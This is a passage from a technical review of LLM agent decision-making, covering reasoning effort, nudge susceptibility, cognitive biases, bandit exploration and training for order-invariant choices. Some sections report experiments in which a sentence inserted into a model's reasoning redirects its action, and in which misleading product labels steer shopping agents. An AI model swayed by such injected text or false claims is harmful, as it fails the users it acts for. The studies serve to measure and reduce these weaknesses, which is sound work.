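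Reasoning changes the answer less often on other tasks. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) forced a model to answer forecasting questions before reasoning. The forced answer matched the model's usual final answer on 67% of questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points on questions like those the model had trained on. A match does not prove that the reasoning merely justified an answer the model had already chosen, since a model may reach the same answer to an easy question with or without reasoning.

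### How one sentence can redirect the reasoning

Okcu and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning text drives the action. They cut the reasoning off at 240 points and added a sentence saying that, on a second look at the grid, the second most probable move was the correct one. The table covers the 201 cases in which the suggested move was not the one the agent eventually made, grouped by the eventual move's probability before the insertion.

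| Probability of the eventual move | Switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

Inserting a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the sentence's content mattered. The forced action also tended to follow the reasoning when the researchers paired the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the action in only 5.8% of cases.

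In this model, then, the reasoning affects the action, so a mistake in the reasoning can affect it too. If a weather agent writes early on that a service covers Martinique when it does not, its later reasoning may well build on that error. The experiment put the sentence into the model's own reasoning, so it does not show that a sentence in a tool's description would have the same effect.

### Cues that look like evidence

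Reasoning can also make an agent more responsive to a misleading cue. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) studied this in web-browsing agents in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers the choice without removing any of them. The researchers ran 3,600 agents on six models. Each agent bought one of two products in each of six grocery categories, for 21,600 choices.

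One group of agents found one product in each pair already selected. Another group saw a label saying that one product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. A third saw no nudge. The researchers randomised the positions and nudged half the agents towards each product, so an agent that ignored the nudge would pick the nudged product 50% of the time. Half the agents ran with reasoning switched off and half with high reasoning effort.

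With high reasoning effort, agents kept the preselected product in 86% of choices, down from 92%, and the odds of keeping it fell by about half. They followed the satisfaction label in 98% of choices, up from 96%. That share had little room to rise, but the odds of following the label increased by about 70%.

The averages combine models that responded very differently to high effort. High effort reduced how often Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product, from 84% to 48%, which eliminated the preselection effect. It increased how often GPT-5.4-mini followed the label, from 91% to 99%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the label every time at both settings. Reasoning weakened the preselection effect mainly in the larger models and strengthened the label's effect mainly in the smaller ones. Halimeh and colleagues had not predicted this pattern and treat it as exploratory.

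A likely explanation is that preselection gives no reason to buy a product, so an agent that compares the two products can easily override it. A satisfaction rating does give a reason, and an agent that reasons more gives it more weight, which is sensible if the rating is true. The experiment assigned the labels without regard to quality, but the agents had no way to know this. The danger for a shopper's agent is that a store may make such claims falsely.

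The effect also appears outside shopping. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) gave models pairs of matched prompts that should have received the same answer, and tracked both answers as the reasoning progressed. Reasoning made the model more confident in whichever answer it was already moving towards. This removed disagreements when the model was moving towards the same answer on both prompts, and created them when it was moving towards different answers.

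*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a related problem in gpt-oss-20b. On a set of factual questions, wrong final answers first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. This is partly because the reasoning is longer at high effort, so the same point is a smaller fraction of the total. After a wrong answer appeared, the model repeated it with growing confidence and made-up details.

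### Anchoring, framing and other cognitive biases

For cognitive biases, longer reasoning has shown no clear benefit. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models from four families on 30 short management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision came in a plain version and in a version with an irrelevant feature, such as an arbitrary number for anchoring. The models answered on a scale with n points, and the bias score is

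s = k × (mean answer with the feature − mean answer without it) / (n − 1)

The factor k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction seen in people. Kraishan limited reasoning to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens where the model allowed it, and sampled each condition ten times, for 12,350 calls in total.

The limits often had little effect on how much the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437, 575 and 620 tokens under the three nonzero limits, while GPT-5.1 used about 117 under all of them. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of calls and Qwen3 in 52%. Kraishan therefore analysed the number of tokens each model actually used, rather than the limit it was given. Only the Claude results really test the effect of gradually increasing reasoning, and only up to a few hundred tokens.

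Bias did not reliably fall in any model as reasoning increased. Ignoring the direction of the shift, bias scores averaged 0.031 higher in reasoning models than in their non-reasoning counterparts, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074. The true difference could be zero, but a large improvement is unlikely, since the lower end of the interval is a reduction of only 0.010 and typical scores were between 0.24 and 0.30.

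Of the six biases, only anchoring clearly ran in the same direction as in humans. Its average score of 0.163 corresponds to a shift of 1.6 points towards the anchor on an 11-point scale. The framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses, ran in the opposite direction, with a score of −0.336. An irrelevant feature still changes an agent's decision when the bias is reversed. Claude and GPT-5.1 moved slightly further from the human direction when they reasoned more.

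Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five test items, by 0.015 on average, but with so few items the result is inconclusive (p = 0.057). Even if the effect is real, the instruction removes only about a tenth of the anchoring.

Earlier evidence on framing was more favourable. Knipper and colleagues found that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than other models but did not resist the other biases better. Their measure counted only shifts in the direction humans show, so a model that overreacted the other way would have looked resistant. Kraishan's measure of size counts shifts in both directions.

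Comparing a model's long and short answers can also be misleading. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines how a model's values influence its estimates. On eight of nine questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was less biased when it reasoned longer. But most models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that their values disfavoured. The disfavoured estimate may have caused both the longer reasoning and the lower bias.

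### Setting the effort for an agent that chooses tools

*ToolSearcher* (2026) compared three general-purpose models with thinking mode on and off and found that thinking did not make them better overall at selecting suitable tools. The paper suggests that extra reasoning can lead a search away from the functions the task requires. It did not measure whether the models' choices depended on the order of the options.

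In Austin and colleagues' tests of three models, reasoning before each choice also did not protect against misleading labels. According to *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, chain-of-thought prompting does not reliably make choices more stable, and using models built for reasoning helps only in some configurations.

For the weather agent, higher effort is most promising when the first service listed gets too many calls and the services differ in ways the agent can read, such as coverage or file limits. It is less promising when the services are equivalent, because there are no relevant differences to find. If the problem is a provider's unverifiable praise, more reasoning could make it worse, since praise is more like the satisfaction label than a preselected option.

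The developer can test whether longer reasoning helps by running the same requests at two effort settings, rotating the order of the tools at each. They should log the number of reasoning tokens each call uses, because a higher setting may not produce more reasoning. A lower flip rate at the higher setting means the agent depends less on tool order, but the developer also needs the success rate to tell whether its choices are any better.

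## Training on expert decisions and on task reward

If an agent still chooses badly after changes to its prompt and reasoning effort, a developer can train it on examples of good decisions or on a score for each result. Schmied and colleagues tried both kinds of training and several run-time corrections on the same task, so their study is the most direct comparison.

### The bandit task

The prompt describes a room with 5, 10 or 20 coloured buttons, and the agent has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. The researchers drew each button's average reward from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each press gives a reward equal to that button's average plus random noise. The prompt lists all earlier presses and their rewards, and the model reasons briefly before it names a button. The agents were Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

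The benchmark is UCB, short for upper confidence bound. After t presses, of which N(a) were of button a, this algorithm gives the button the value

UCB(a) = average reward from a + α · √(ln t / N(a))

and presses the button with the highest value. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and the constant α sets its size. The bonus is infinite for an untried button, so UCB presses every button once before it repeats any.

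The untrained agents stopped exploring early. With ten buttons, the 2B model tried 40% of them and the two larger models tried 65%, and they tried almost no new buttons after the first ten steps. Doubling the run to 100 steps did not change this. When the researchers told the models to answer without reasoning, coverage fell to about 25%. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models showed the same pattern. Wording also mattered: the 27B model tried almost 90% of ten options when they were labelled with numbers instead of colours.

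In the frequency-bias test, the 2B model chose the most frequently pressed button 96% of the time and the 27B model 14%. The researchers counted a choice as biased only if another button in the history had given a higher reward.

### The knowing–doing test

Schmied and colleagues measured the knowing–doing gap by asking the 27B model to write out the UCB algorithm, compute each button's value, and press the button with the highest one. They counted the reasoning as correct if the model's values ranked the right button highest. They called a press optimal if the model chose that button, and greedy if it chose the best button it had already tried. The table gives the share of all presses.

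| Reasoning | Greedy press | Optimal press | Other press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Wrong | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The top row adds up to about 90%, slightly more than the 87% in the paper's main text, and greedy presses make up 64% of that row.

These figures probably overstate how often the model decides one thing and does another. An untried button has an infinite value, so an agent that leaves one untried fails the test on every later step, sometimes dozens of times. The test also checks only the computed values. In the paper's sample response, the model correctly gives the untried buttons infinite values but then writes that green, which it has already tried, has the highest value. The model makes this error in its reasoning, before it names an action.

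The researchers gave the model firmer instructions to put untried buttons first and explained that an infinite value always beats a finite one, but the results stayed similar. Austin and colleagues had more success with the instruction "Make sure to explore", perhaps because their prompt listed each untried option with a count of zero.

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing–doing gap, but it reports this test only for the untrained 27B model. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar test, with three options, on a 7-billion-parameter agent trained to read scientific papers. The trained agent acted on its correct reasoning 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both models reasoned correctly on fewer than 17% of steps, so the comparison covers only a small and possibly unusual part of each run.

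### How reward changes the weights

In each training round, the agent plays 16 bandits from a pool of 512, which gives 800 decisions. If the model's text does not include a valid button, the surrounding program presses one at random and deducts five points. Penalties between 1 and 10 points worked in early trials, while a penalty of 100 made training unstable.

The program then gives each press a score called the advantage, A. It adds up the rewards from that press to the end of the run and subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the usual total. A press that earns a low reward can therefore still score well if it leads to better presses later, which is how reward can teach an agent to explore. But the score is noisy because the total also depends on all the later presses and on luck.

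Training adjusts the weights to maximise the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A) − 0.05 · D

over the collected decisions. Here ρ is the probability of the model's text under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2.

Suppose a decision has an advantage of 2. Raising its probability by 20% lifts the first term from 2 to 2.4, and raising it further in the same update adds nothing. If the advantage is −2, the term improves from −2 to −1.6 as the ratio falls from 1 to 0.8, and then stops improving. Taking the smaller of the two products keeps the full penalty when an update changes a probability in the wrong direction. For example, if the ratio for the bad decision rises to 1.5, the term is −3 instead of −2.4.

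The last term, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the original model. Penalizing this drift makes the agent less likely to lose general language ability for a small gain in reward.

The researchers did not use GRPO because it compares several outputs for the same prompt, which would mean trying several actions at every step and resetting the environment each time. They tried LoRA adapters on the 9B and 27B models and found that these did not do enough to improve the agents' decisions. A developer cannot assume that LoRA will work for this kind of training, even though it was enough to train a tool preference into Qwen3-8B.

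### What the trained agents did differently

After 30,000 updates, the share of the ten buttons that the 2B model tried had risen by 12 percentage points on bandits that were not used in training. This share fell at first and was below its starting level after 10,000 updates, so a developer who stopped there would have concluded that the training made greediness worse.

Frequency bias also fell, but only partly. When the history contained up to ten repetitions, the model chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%. Most of the difference went to buttons that were neither the most frequent nor the best so far, which rose from 8% of choices to 35%. Some of those presses were probably useful exploration, and others may have been mistakes. With many repetitions the bias remained strong, and across the whole test the model still chose the most frequent button 67% of the time.

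Training lowered the 2B model's regret with 5, 10 and 20 buttons. According to the main text, it also lowered the 9B model's regret, but according to the appendix, the untrained 9B model did better in the same experiment. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the trained model explored more and that 50 steps were too few for the extra exploration to improve its results.

The 2B model also improved on two other tasks. The first was recommending films to users from short profiles. The model barely matched random choice before training and performed about as well as a version of UCB designed for such profiles afterwards. The second was tic-tac-toe, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The model's average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against a random opponent, and from −0.95 to 0 against a strong search program. An average of 0 is the best possible against perfect play.

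The tic-tac-toe prompt listed the legal moves. Without that list, the trained agent scored only 0.45 against the random opponent, so listing the moves still added 0.30 points after training. For the weather agent, the equivalent would be to remove, before training begins, the services that do not cover the location, so that the agent does not have to learn from failures information the program already has.

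Written reasoning was essential in the bandit task. After training to name a button directly, the 2B model barely matched the untrained model with reasoning. Doubling the 2B model's output limit from 256 to 512 tokens brought it level with the trained 9B model but lengthened training.

### A fixed rule, a bonus and an expert

Schmied and colleagues then compared ordinary reinforcement learning with simpler ways to make an agent explore. In the simplest, the program presses every button once before the model chooses. They also tested pressing random buttons on 10% of steps, providing a summary of past results, asking the model to correct its first answer, sampling 16 answers, and relabelling the buttons at every step. The relabelling also changed the names in the history, so the history stayed usable.

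| Correction | Changes the weights | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Try every button first | No | Largest gain of the exploration methods, at every model size |
| Reinforcement learning on reward | Yes | Coverage up 12 points in the 2B model |
| The same, plus 1 point for each untried button | Yes | Coverage up from about 50% to 70%, with lower regret |
| Supervised fine-tuning on UCB's decisions | Yes | Regret close to UCB's |

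The fixed rule worked so well because the models chose sensibly once they had tried every button. Their main fault was failing to try them all, and a few lines of code can do that for them. The one-point bonus addresses the same fault by rewarding the agent immediately for pressing an untried button. Without the bonus, the benefit of exploring would show up only in noisy totals.

For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers recorded 32,000 runs of UCB, or 1.6 million decisions. One version of the data contained only UCB's choices, while the other also included its calculation written out in words, with each button's count, average and value. Training on either version brought the 2B model's regret close to UCB's, so imitation, unlike reinforcement learning, did not need written reasoning in this task.

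To estimate how much exploration helps, suppose one press reveals a button's average exactly, and the agent tries k buttons, then presses the best of them for the remaining steps. Trial presses earn zero on average, so the expected total over 50 steps is (50 − k) · m(k), where m(k) is the expected highest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the resulting regret.

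| Buttons tried | Regret with 10 buttons | Regret with 20 buttons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29.6 | 46.0 |
| 5 | 24.6 | 41.0 |
| 9 | 16.1 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 31.8 |
| 20 | – | 37.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised the number of buttons an agent tried from roughly four to five, which recovers about a third of what the agent would gain by trying all ten. With 20 buttons, trying all of them produces more regret than stopping at nine. This explains why the larger untrained models, which tried about nine, had lower regret than UCB in that version. Schmied and colleagues attribute that result to the run being short.

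So reinforcement learning on reward alone was a slow way to learn what a fixed rule or an expert could supply. If the expert is an algorithm as simple as UCB, the developer can usually run it directly instead of training a model to copy it. Training is easier to justify when the agent must combine exploration with reading, or when nobody can write down a good policy.

### Expert help in the prompt or in the weights

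A developer can also put the expert's calculations in the prompt. In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) compared this with fine-tuning on 16 bandit tasks and two film-recommendation tasks. They gave the model both parts of each option's UCB value, the estimated reward and the exploration bonus, so it only had to add them and pick the option with the largest total. In another condition, they put five complete expert runs in the prompt as examples. For the fine-tuning condition, they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict the expert's next choice.

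The table gives each agent's win rate, which is the percentage of comparisons with other models and methods in which the agent earned significantly more reward. A statistical tie does not count as a win.

| Correction | Flash, bandits | Pro, bandits | Flash, films | Pro, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw log of results) | 27.7 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Summary of results | 34.8 | 60.0 | – | – |
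| Computed values | 32.2 | 59.6 | 46.4 | 64.3 |
| Expert examples and computed values | 50.2 | 56.4 | 60.7 | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuning on raw logs | 65.6 | – | 28.6 | – |
| Fine-tuning with computed values | 28.3 | – | 89.3 | – |
| The expert algorithm itself | 90.6 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 96.4 |

The best fine-tuned version of Flash beat the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on both bandits and film recommendation, but the training format that worked best for bandits worked worst for films. Recommending films requires a statistical estimate from each user's profile, which a model can hardly work out from a raw log, so computed values probably help more there. On bandits, fine-tuning with the processed history made Flash slightly worse than before. The paper is inconsistent about whether that history contained computed values or only a summary.

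The effect of help in the prompt also depended on the model. Computed values did not help the small Gemma models on bandits, and expert examples made Pro worse on films. Even with the computed values, Flash chose the best option only 16.8% of the time over long runs of the yes-or-no reward tasks, compared with 65% for UCB. Flash was failing to add and compare numbers, which the surrounding program could have done.

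Fine-tuning carried over to harder problems. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Flash on tasks with five clearly different options and tested it on tasks with 20 similar ones. Its win rate was 48.4%, compared with 34.0% for the model that was given a summary but not fine-tuned. Training on a hard task gave better results overall than training on an easy one.

### Where imitation and reward fail

A low average regret can hide runs in which the agent gives up on the best option. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, looked for such runs in Qwen2.5 models trained on five-option bandits. Training used 50 steps and testing used 300. The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning on UCB's calculations with three rewards for reinforcement learning. One was the bandit's own payment. Another removed the luck from it:

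reward = (v_chosen − v_worst) / (v_best − v_worst)

where v is an option's true average. Only a developer with a simulator, or with measured success rates, can compute this. The last reward was 1 if the agent chose the same option as UCB and 0 otherwise.

The table covers the 7B model over 64 test runs. A greedy choice picks the option with the best average so far. The last column counts runs in which the agent never chose the best option again after step 50.

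| Agent | Average reward | Best option chosen | Greedy choices | Best option abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0 runs |
| Supervised on UCB | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 4 runs |
| RL, bandit's payment | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 1 run |
| RL, luck removed | 1.01 | 81.1% | 95.8% | 2 runs |
| RL, agreement with UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 5 runs |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 2 runs |
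| Always greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 16 runs |

Every kind of training raised Qwen2.5's average reward and made it greedier, whereas reinforcement learning had made Gemma2's 2B model explore more. These results are compatible because the untrained agents had opposite faults. Gemma2 settled on an option too soon, while Qwen2.5 chose the best-looking option on fewer than half of the first 50 steps. In both cases, training moved the agent towards behaviour that earned more reward within the 50 steps it practised on.

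The trained agents abandoned the best option in up to five of 64 runs, which the untrained model never did. These counts are too small to rank the training methods, but they suggest that a developer who cares about the worst case should look at individual runs, since an agent could do well on average while always serving a few users poorly.

The agent that was rewarded for agreeing with UCB learned a subtly different formula. In 98% of its written reasoning, the exploration bonus was proportional to √(ln(N(a) + 1) / N(a)), which uses the option's own count where UCB uses the total number of steps. With the constant of 0.5 that Chen and colleagues used, UCB's bonus for an option tried once grows from 0.99 at step 50 to 1.19 at step 300, while the learned bonus stays at 0.42. The agent may therefore never retry an option that gives a low reward the first time. Late in a run, UCB mostly picks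 the best option so far, so the agent could earn nearly all of its reward without learning the rest of the algorithm.

Supervised imitation followed UCB more closely but could fail on unfamiliar numbers. An agent trained on rewards of 0 and 1 made systematic arithmetic errors when given negative rewards, and then often ignored its own results. An agent trained on rewards that could be negative did well on both kinds of bandit. Expert data should therefore cover the full range of results the agent may receive, which for a weather service includes timeouts, empty replies and prices.

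Using the luck-free score as the reward improved the 7B model but not the 3B model. The 3B model did learn from UCB's decisions, both when trained on them as supervised examples and when rewarded for agreeing with them. Small models may need expert decisions to learn from because they seldom find good behaviour on their own.

### Household, shopping and search agents

Finding an expert or writing a fixed rule is harder for tasks with many stages. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, trained Qwen2.5 models on simulated household chores and online shopping. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with and without written reasoning before each action.

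| Model and training | Chores, reasoning | Chores, no reasoning | Shopping, reasoning | Shopping, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, supervised | 39.7 | 19.9 | 26.4 | 12.8 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 72.8 | 83.6 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| 7B, supervised | 63.8 | 46.4 | 60.3 | 50.6 |
| 7B, GRPO | 77.6 | 86.8 | 66.1 | 72.9 |

Reinforcement learning beat imitation in every column, the reverse of the bandit result. The size of its lead is uncertain because another comparison in the same paper reports 71% for supervised training on the household chores, using an unspecified model. A supervised agent can only be as good as its examples. UCB provides nearly ideal examples for a bandit, but few developers have a source of examples that good for household chores.

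Removing the reasoning hurt the supervised agents but helped those trained with GRPO. Zhang and Zhang found that a model which reasons first spreads its probability over fewer actions, so it tries fewer of them during training. They had the model name the action before its reasoning early in training, then restored the usual order. This raised success on the chores from 73% to 83% for the smaller model and from 78% to 86% for the larger. Training with no reasoning did about as well. In the bandit task, removing the reasoning ruined the training, probably because the agent had to work out averages from a raw log.

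Training on task reward can also reduce exploration in these settings. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) listed the places, objects and possible actions in three text-based worlds and measured what share of them an agent discovered in up to 100 steps without a task. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% before training and 18.8% after GRPO on task reward. The training still raised its success rate from 23.4% to 73.9% on tasks like those it had practised.

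The researchers then gave one training run in six to pure exploration, rewarding the agent for the share of possible discoveries it made. Success rose further, to 77.2%, and to 79.5% when the agent could also explore before receiving its task. In failed runs, the share of repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%. This looks like a reduction in frequency bias, but many of the repeated actions were invalid ones that the agent kept retrying. Calculating the reward requires a list of everything worth finding, which a developer may not have for a live website.

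An exploration reward does not always help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a document-search agent with a small bonus for retrieving a combination of passages that no other attempt in the batch had found. The agent improved more without the bonus. The untrained model already used 40 to 45 different query sequences per problem, so it had little need for more variety. A cluster fault also stopped the training run with the bonus after 700 of its 1,000 steps, so the comparison is unfair to the bonus.

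Larger models may need less of this training. In tests by Ye and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5% of the listed items without special training, and GPT-4.1 discovered 49.3%. When the researchers gave Opus's notes to an untrained Qwen3-4B agent, the agent's success rose by 8.6 points, so a stronger model can do some of the exploring for a weaker one. The trained agents in all these comparisons were small or older models. The bandit results of Schmied and colleagues come from Gemma2 models with 50 steps and stable rewards, so they do not show how much a current frontier agent would gain from training.

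Task reward also has no direct effect on a bias that doesn't hurt task performance, such as always calling the first of two equally good weather services. To remove it, the developer has to reward something else, such as choosing the same service regardless of the order in which the services are listed.

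## Training the model to choose the same option in any order

A developer can train a model to ignore the order of what it reads. The simplest way is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer takes a question with a known answer, writes the prompt in several orders, and trains the model to give that answer to every version. With reinforcement learning, the developer instead has the model answer under several orders and then scores its answers.

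### Fine-tuning on reordered copies

In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the supervised approach, position-aware fine-tuning (PAFT), on three open-weight models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They drew 2,000 training questions from each of five datasets. Each SearchQA or SQuAD v2 prompt contains a question and five documents, one of which is relevant. Each GSM8K or CM17K prompt contains a maths problem and four solved examples. Each SST2 prompt contains a sentence from a film review and 16 examples labelled positive or negative. The researchers shuffled the documents or examples into eight random orders, so these tests concern the order of the context, not of answer options.

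Their consistency rate is the share of the eight orders that produce the most common answer, averaged over questions. If six orders give "Paris", the question counts as 0.75. The stricter measure used so far requires the same answer in every order, so the question would count as zero. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning on reordered copies for Llama-3.2-3B, in percent.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, reordered copies | Consistency rate, ordinary | Consistency rate, reordered copies |
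|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 58.7 | 56.3 | 81.2 | 86.5 |
| SQuAD v2 | 73.7 | 58.1 | 89.0 | 82.6 |
| GSM8K | 22.9 | 14.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| CM17K | 15.1 | 10.0 | 70.5 | 77.1 |
| SST2 | 89.5 | 87.6 | 99.1 | 99.1 |

On SearchQA, the consistency rate rose by about 5 points and accuracy fell by about 2. The model also repeated its wrong answers more, giving the most common one in 33.5% of orders on average, compared with 25.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Across all three models and five datasets, training on reordered copies lowered accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons and raised the consistency rate in 12. On SQuAD v2, Llama got worse on both measures, so lower accuracy does not always come with higher consistency.

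The model fits the training target best by giving the right answer in every order, so the target does not favour consistent mistakes. The problem appears on new questions, and Chu and colleagues suggest that overfitting or the loss of earlier abilities causes it. The amount of training makes overfitting likely. The ordinary model was trained on 2,000 examples and the other on 16,000, each for three passes, so the second model was trained on each question 24 times instead of three. With eight examples per update, its weights changed 6,000 times instead of 750.

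The comparison is therefore evidence against this recipe, but weaker evidence against reordered training data in general. A developer could reshuffle the options on each pass through the same 2,000 questions, which would add variety without adding training updates, but Chu and colleagues did not include that version.

### Comparing answers across orders

Dual group advantage optimization (DGAO), the reinforcement-learning method that Chu and colleagues propose, starts with supervised fine-tuning on half of the 16,000 reordered examples. In the second stage, on the other half, the model answers each question once in each of its eight orders. An answer earns a reward R of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then computes two advantages:

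within the group = R − R_group

between groups = R_group − b

Here R_group is the average reward over the eight orders of one question, and b is the average over all questions in the batch. The first advantage favours right answers over wrong ones to the same question. The second favours questions that the model gets right in most orders. A weight α combines them:

combined advantage = α · (R_group − b) + (1 − α) · (R − R_group)

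The method rescales the results across the batch, then uses them in a clipped update like the one Schmied and colleagues used for their bandit agents.

Suppose a batch has two questions. The model answers one correctly in six of eight orders and the other in two, so b is 0.5. The table gives the combined advantage before rescaling.

| Answer | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, on the question with six right answers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
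| Wrong, on the same question | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| Right, on the question with two right answers | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Wrong, on the same question | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Chu and colleagues used α = 0.5 in their main experiments. At that value, R_group cancels out and the combined advantage is ½(R − b), so all correct answers in a batch get the same advantage, whatever the model answered in the other orders. Their main setting therefore rewards correct answers relative to the batch average and has no separate reward for stability, although they describe the between-group term as rewarding stability.

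A higher α rewards stability but can also make wrong answers more likely. In the example, training at α = 0.8 reinforces a wrong answer to the easier question because the model got that question right in most other orders, and it discourages a right answer to the harder question. The SearchQA results fit this. As α rose from 0.5 to 0.8, Llama's consistency rate rose from 84.7% to 87.5%, while its accuracy fell from 62.5% to 59.8%. At α = 1, both were lower, at 80.4% and 57.8%.

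The consistency rate was also low at α = 0, at 80.3%. At this setting, a question that the model gets right in all eight orders has no effect on training, because no answer scores above the group's average. At α = 0.5, the method still reinforces those answers, which may make them more stable.

DGAO produced higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning in all 15 comparisons and a higher consistency rate in 14. Most gains were small, with medians of 0.7 points for accuracy and 0.4 for the consistency rate. SearchQA was the exception, with gains of 2.3 to 3.8 points on both measures. Versions of Llama and Qwen with 11 and 14 billion parameters improved by similar amounts. DGAO also remained better when the prompt grew from five documents to 32. With 32 documents, Llama's accuracy on SQuAD v2 was 63.9% after DGAO, 60.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.5% after training on reordered copies.

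The three methods did not receive equal training. DGAO had the same 16,000 reordered examples as PAFT but used only half of them for imitation, and the ordinary model had an eighth as many examples. Separating the method's effect from that of extra training would require training the ordinary model for longer, or following its training with reinforcement learning without reordering.

### Simpler corrections on the same questions

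Chu and colleagues also compared DGAO with corrections that need no training on reordered examples. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B on SearchQA.

| Correction | Accuracy | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 58.7 | 81.2 |
| Instruction to ignore order | 58.4 | 81.1 |
| Relevant document first | 62.5 | 88.0 |
| Relevant document last | 62.2 | 87.4 |
| Search for a good order (GlobalE) | 58.9 | 81.2 |
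| Search for a good order (DEmO) | 59.3 | 81.9 |
| Changed attention (PINE) | 52.2 | 75.3 |
| Rescaled internal position signals (SPHS) | 47.8 | 67.7 |
| Fine-tuning on reordered copies | 56.3 | 86.5 |
| DGAO | 62.5 | 84.7 |

Adding "please do not consider the order of text when answering" had almost no effect, and results on the other four datasets changed by at most 0.4 points. Similarly, in the shopping experiments by Besbes and colleagues, an instruction to ignore position left most of the bias in place.

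Placing the relevant document first matched DGAO's accuracy and achieved a higher consistency rate, 87.99% against 84.72%. Part of that lead arises because the relevant document stays fixed and only the four irrelevant ones are reordered. The method also requires knowing which document is relevant. A search engine's relevance scores could be used to guess, with the same risk as guessing the best weather service. The researchers could not use the method on the maths and review tasks, which have no single relevant example to move.

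PINE, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, changes the attention computation in a way that should make the order of passages irrelevant. In this comparison, it lowered both accuracy and the consistency rate by 5 to 8 points on all five datasets. A method that removes order effects by design should not lower consistency, so the result may reflect how the researchers implemented it for this model.

### Rewarding agreement between orders

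Permutation-aware GRPO (PA-GRPO) adds an explicit reward for agreement. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, developed it for multiple-choice questions and for judging which of two answers is better. Here the options themselves change places. Training works as follows:

1. Write each question in several orders. A comparison of two answers needs both orders, and a question with four options gets its four rotations plus the reverse of the original.
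2. Sample eight responses to each version.
3. Translate each label back into the option it stood for, so that "A" in one order and "B" in the other can count as the same choice.
4. Give each response 1 point for the right option and −1 for a wrong one, with small adjustments for length and format.
5. Add an agreement reward. With two options, pair the first response under one order with the first under the other, the second with the second, and so on. Both members of a pair get 1 point if they chose the same option and −1 if they did not. With four options, a response gets 1 point if it matches the single most common choice across all orders, and −1 otherwise.
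6. Subtract the average reward of all responses under all orders, and divide by their standard deviation. The result is the advantage. Ordinary GRPO does this calculation separately for each order and has no agreement reward.

For example, a model compares two answers and gives two responses for each order of the answers. This example leaves out the adjustments for length and format. Both responses are right for the first order. For the second order, the first response is wrong and the second is right.

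| Order | Response | Correctness | Agreement | Total | PA-GRPO advantage | Ordinary GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, right | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| First | 2, right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Second | 1, wrong | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.51 | −1 |
| Second | 2, right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 1 |

The four totals have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.66, which give the advantages in the sixth column. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from the first order because both responses earned the same reward. Although both are right, PA-GRPO reinforces one and slightly discourages the other because the other's partner was wrong. Responses are paired arbitrarily, so this adds noise that averages out only over many samples.

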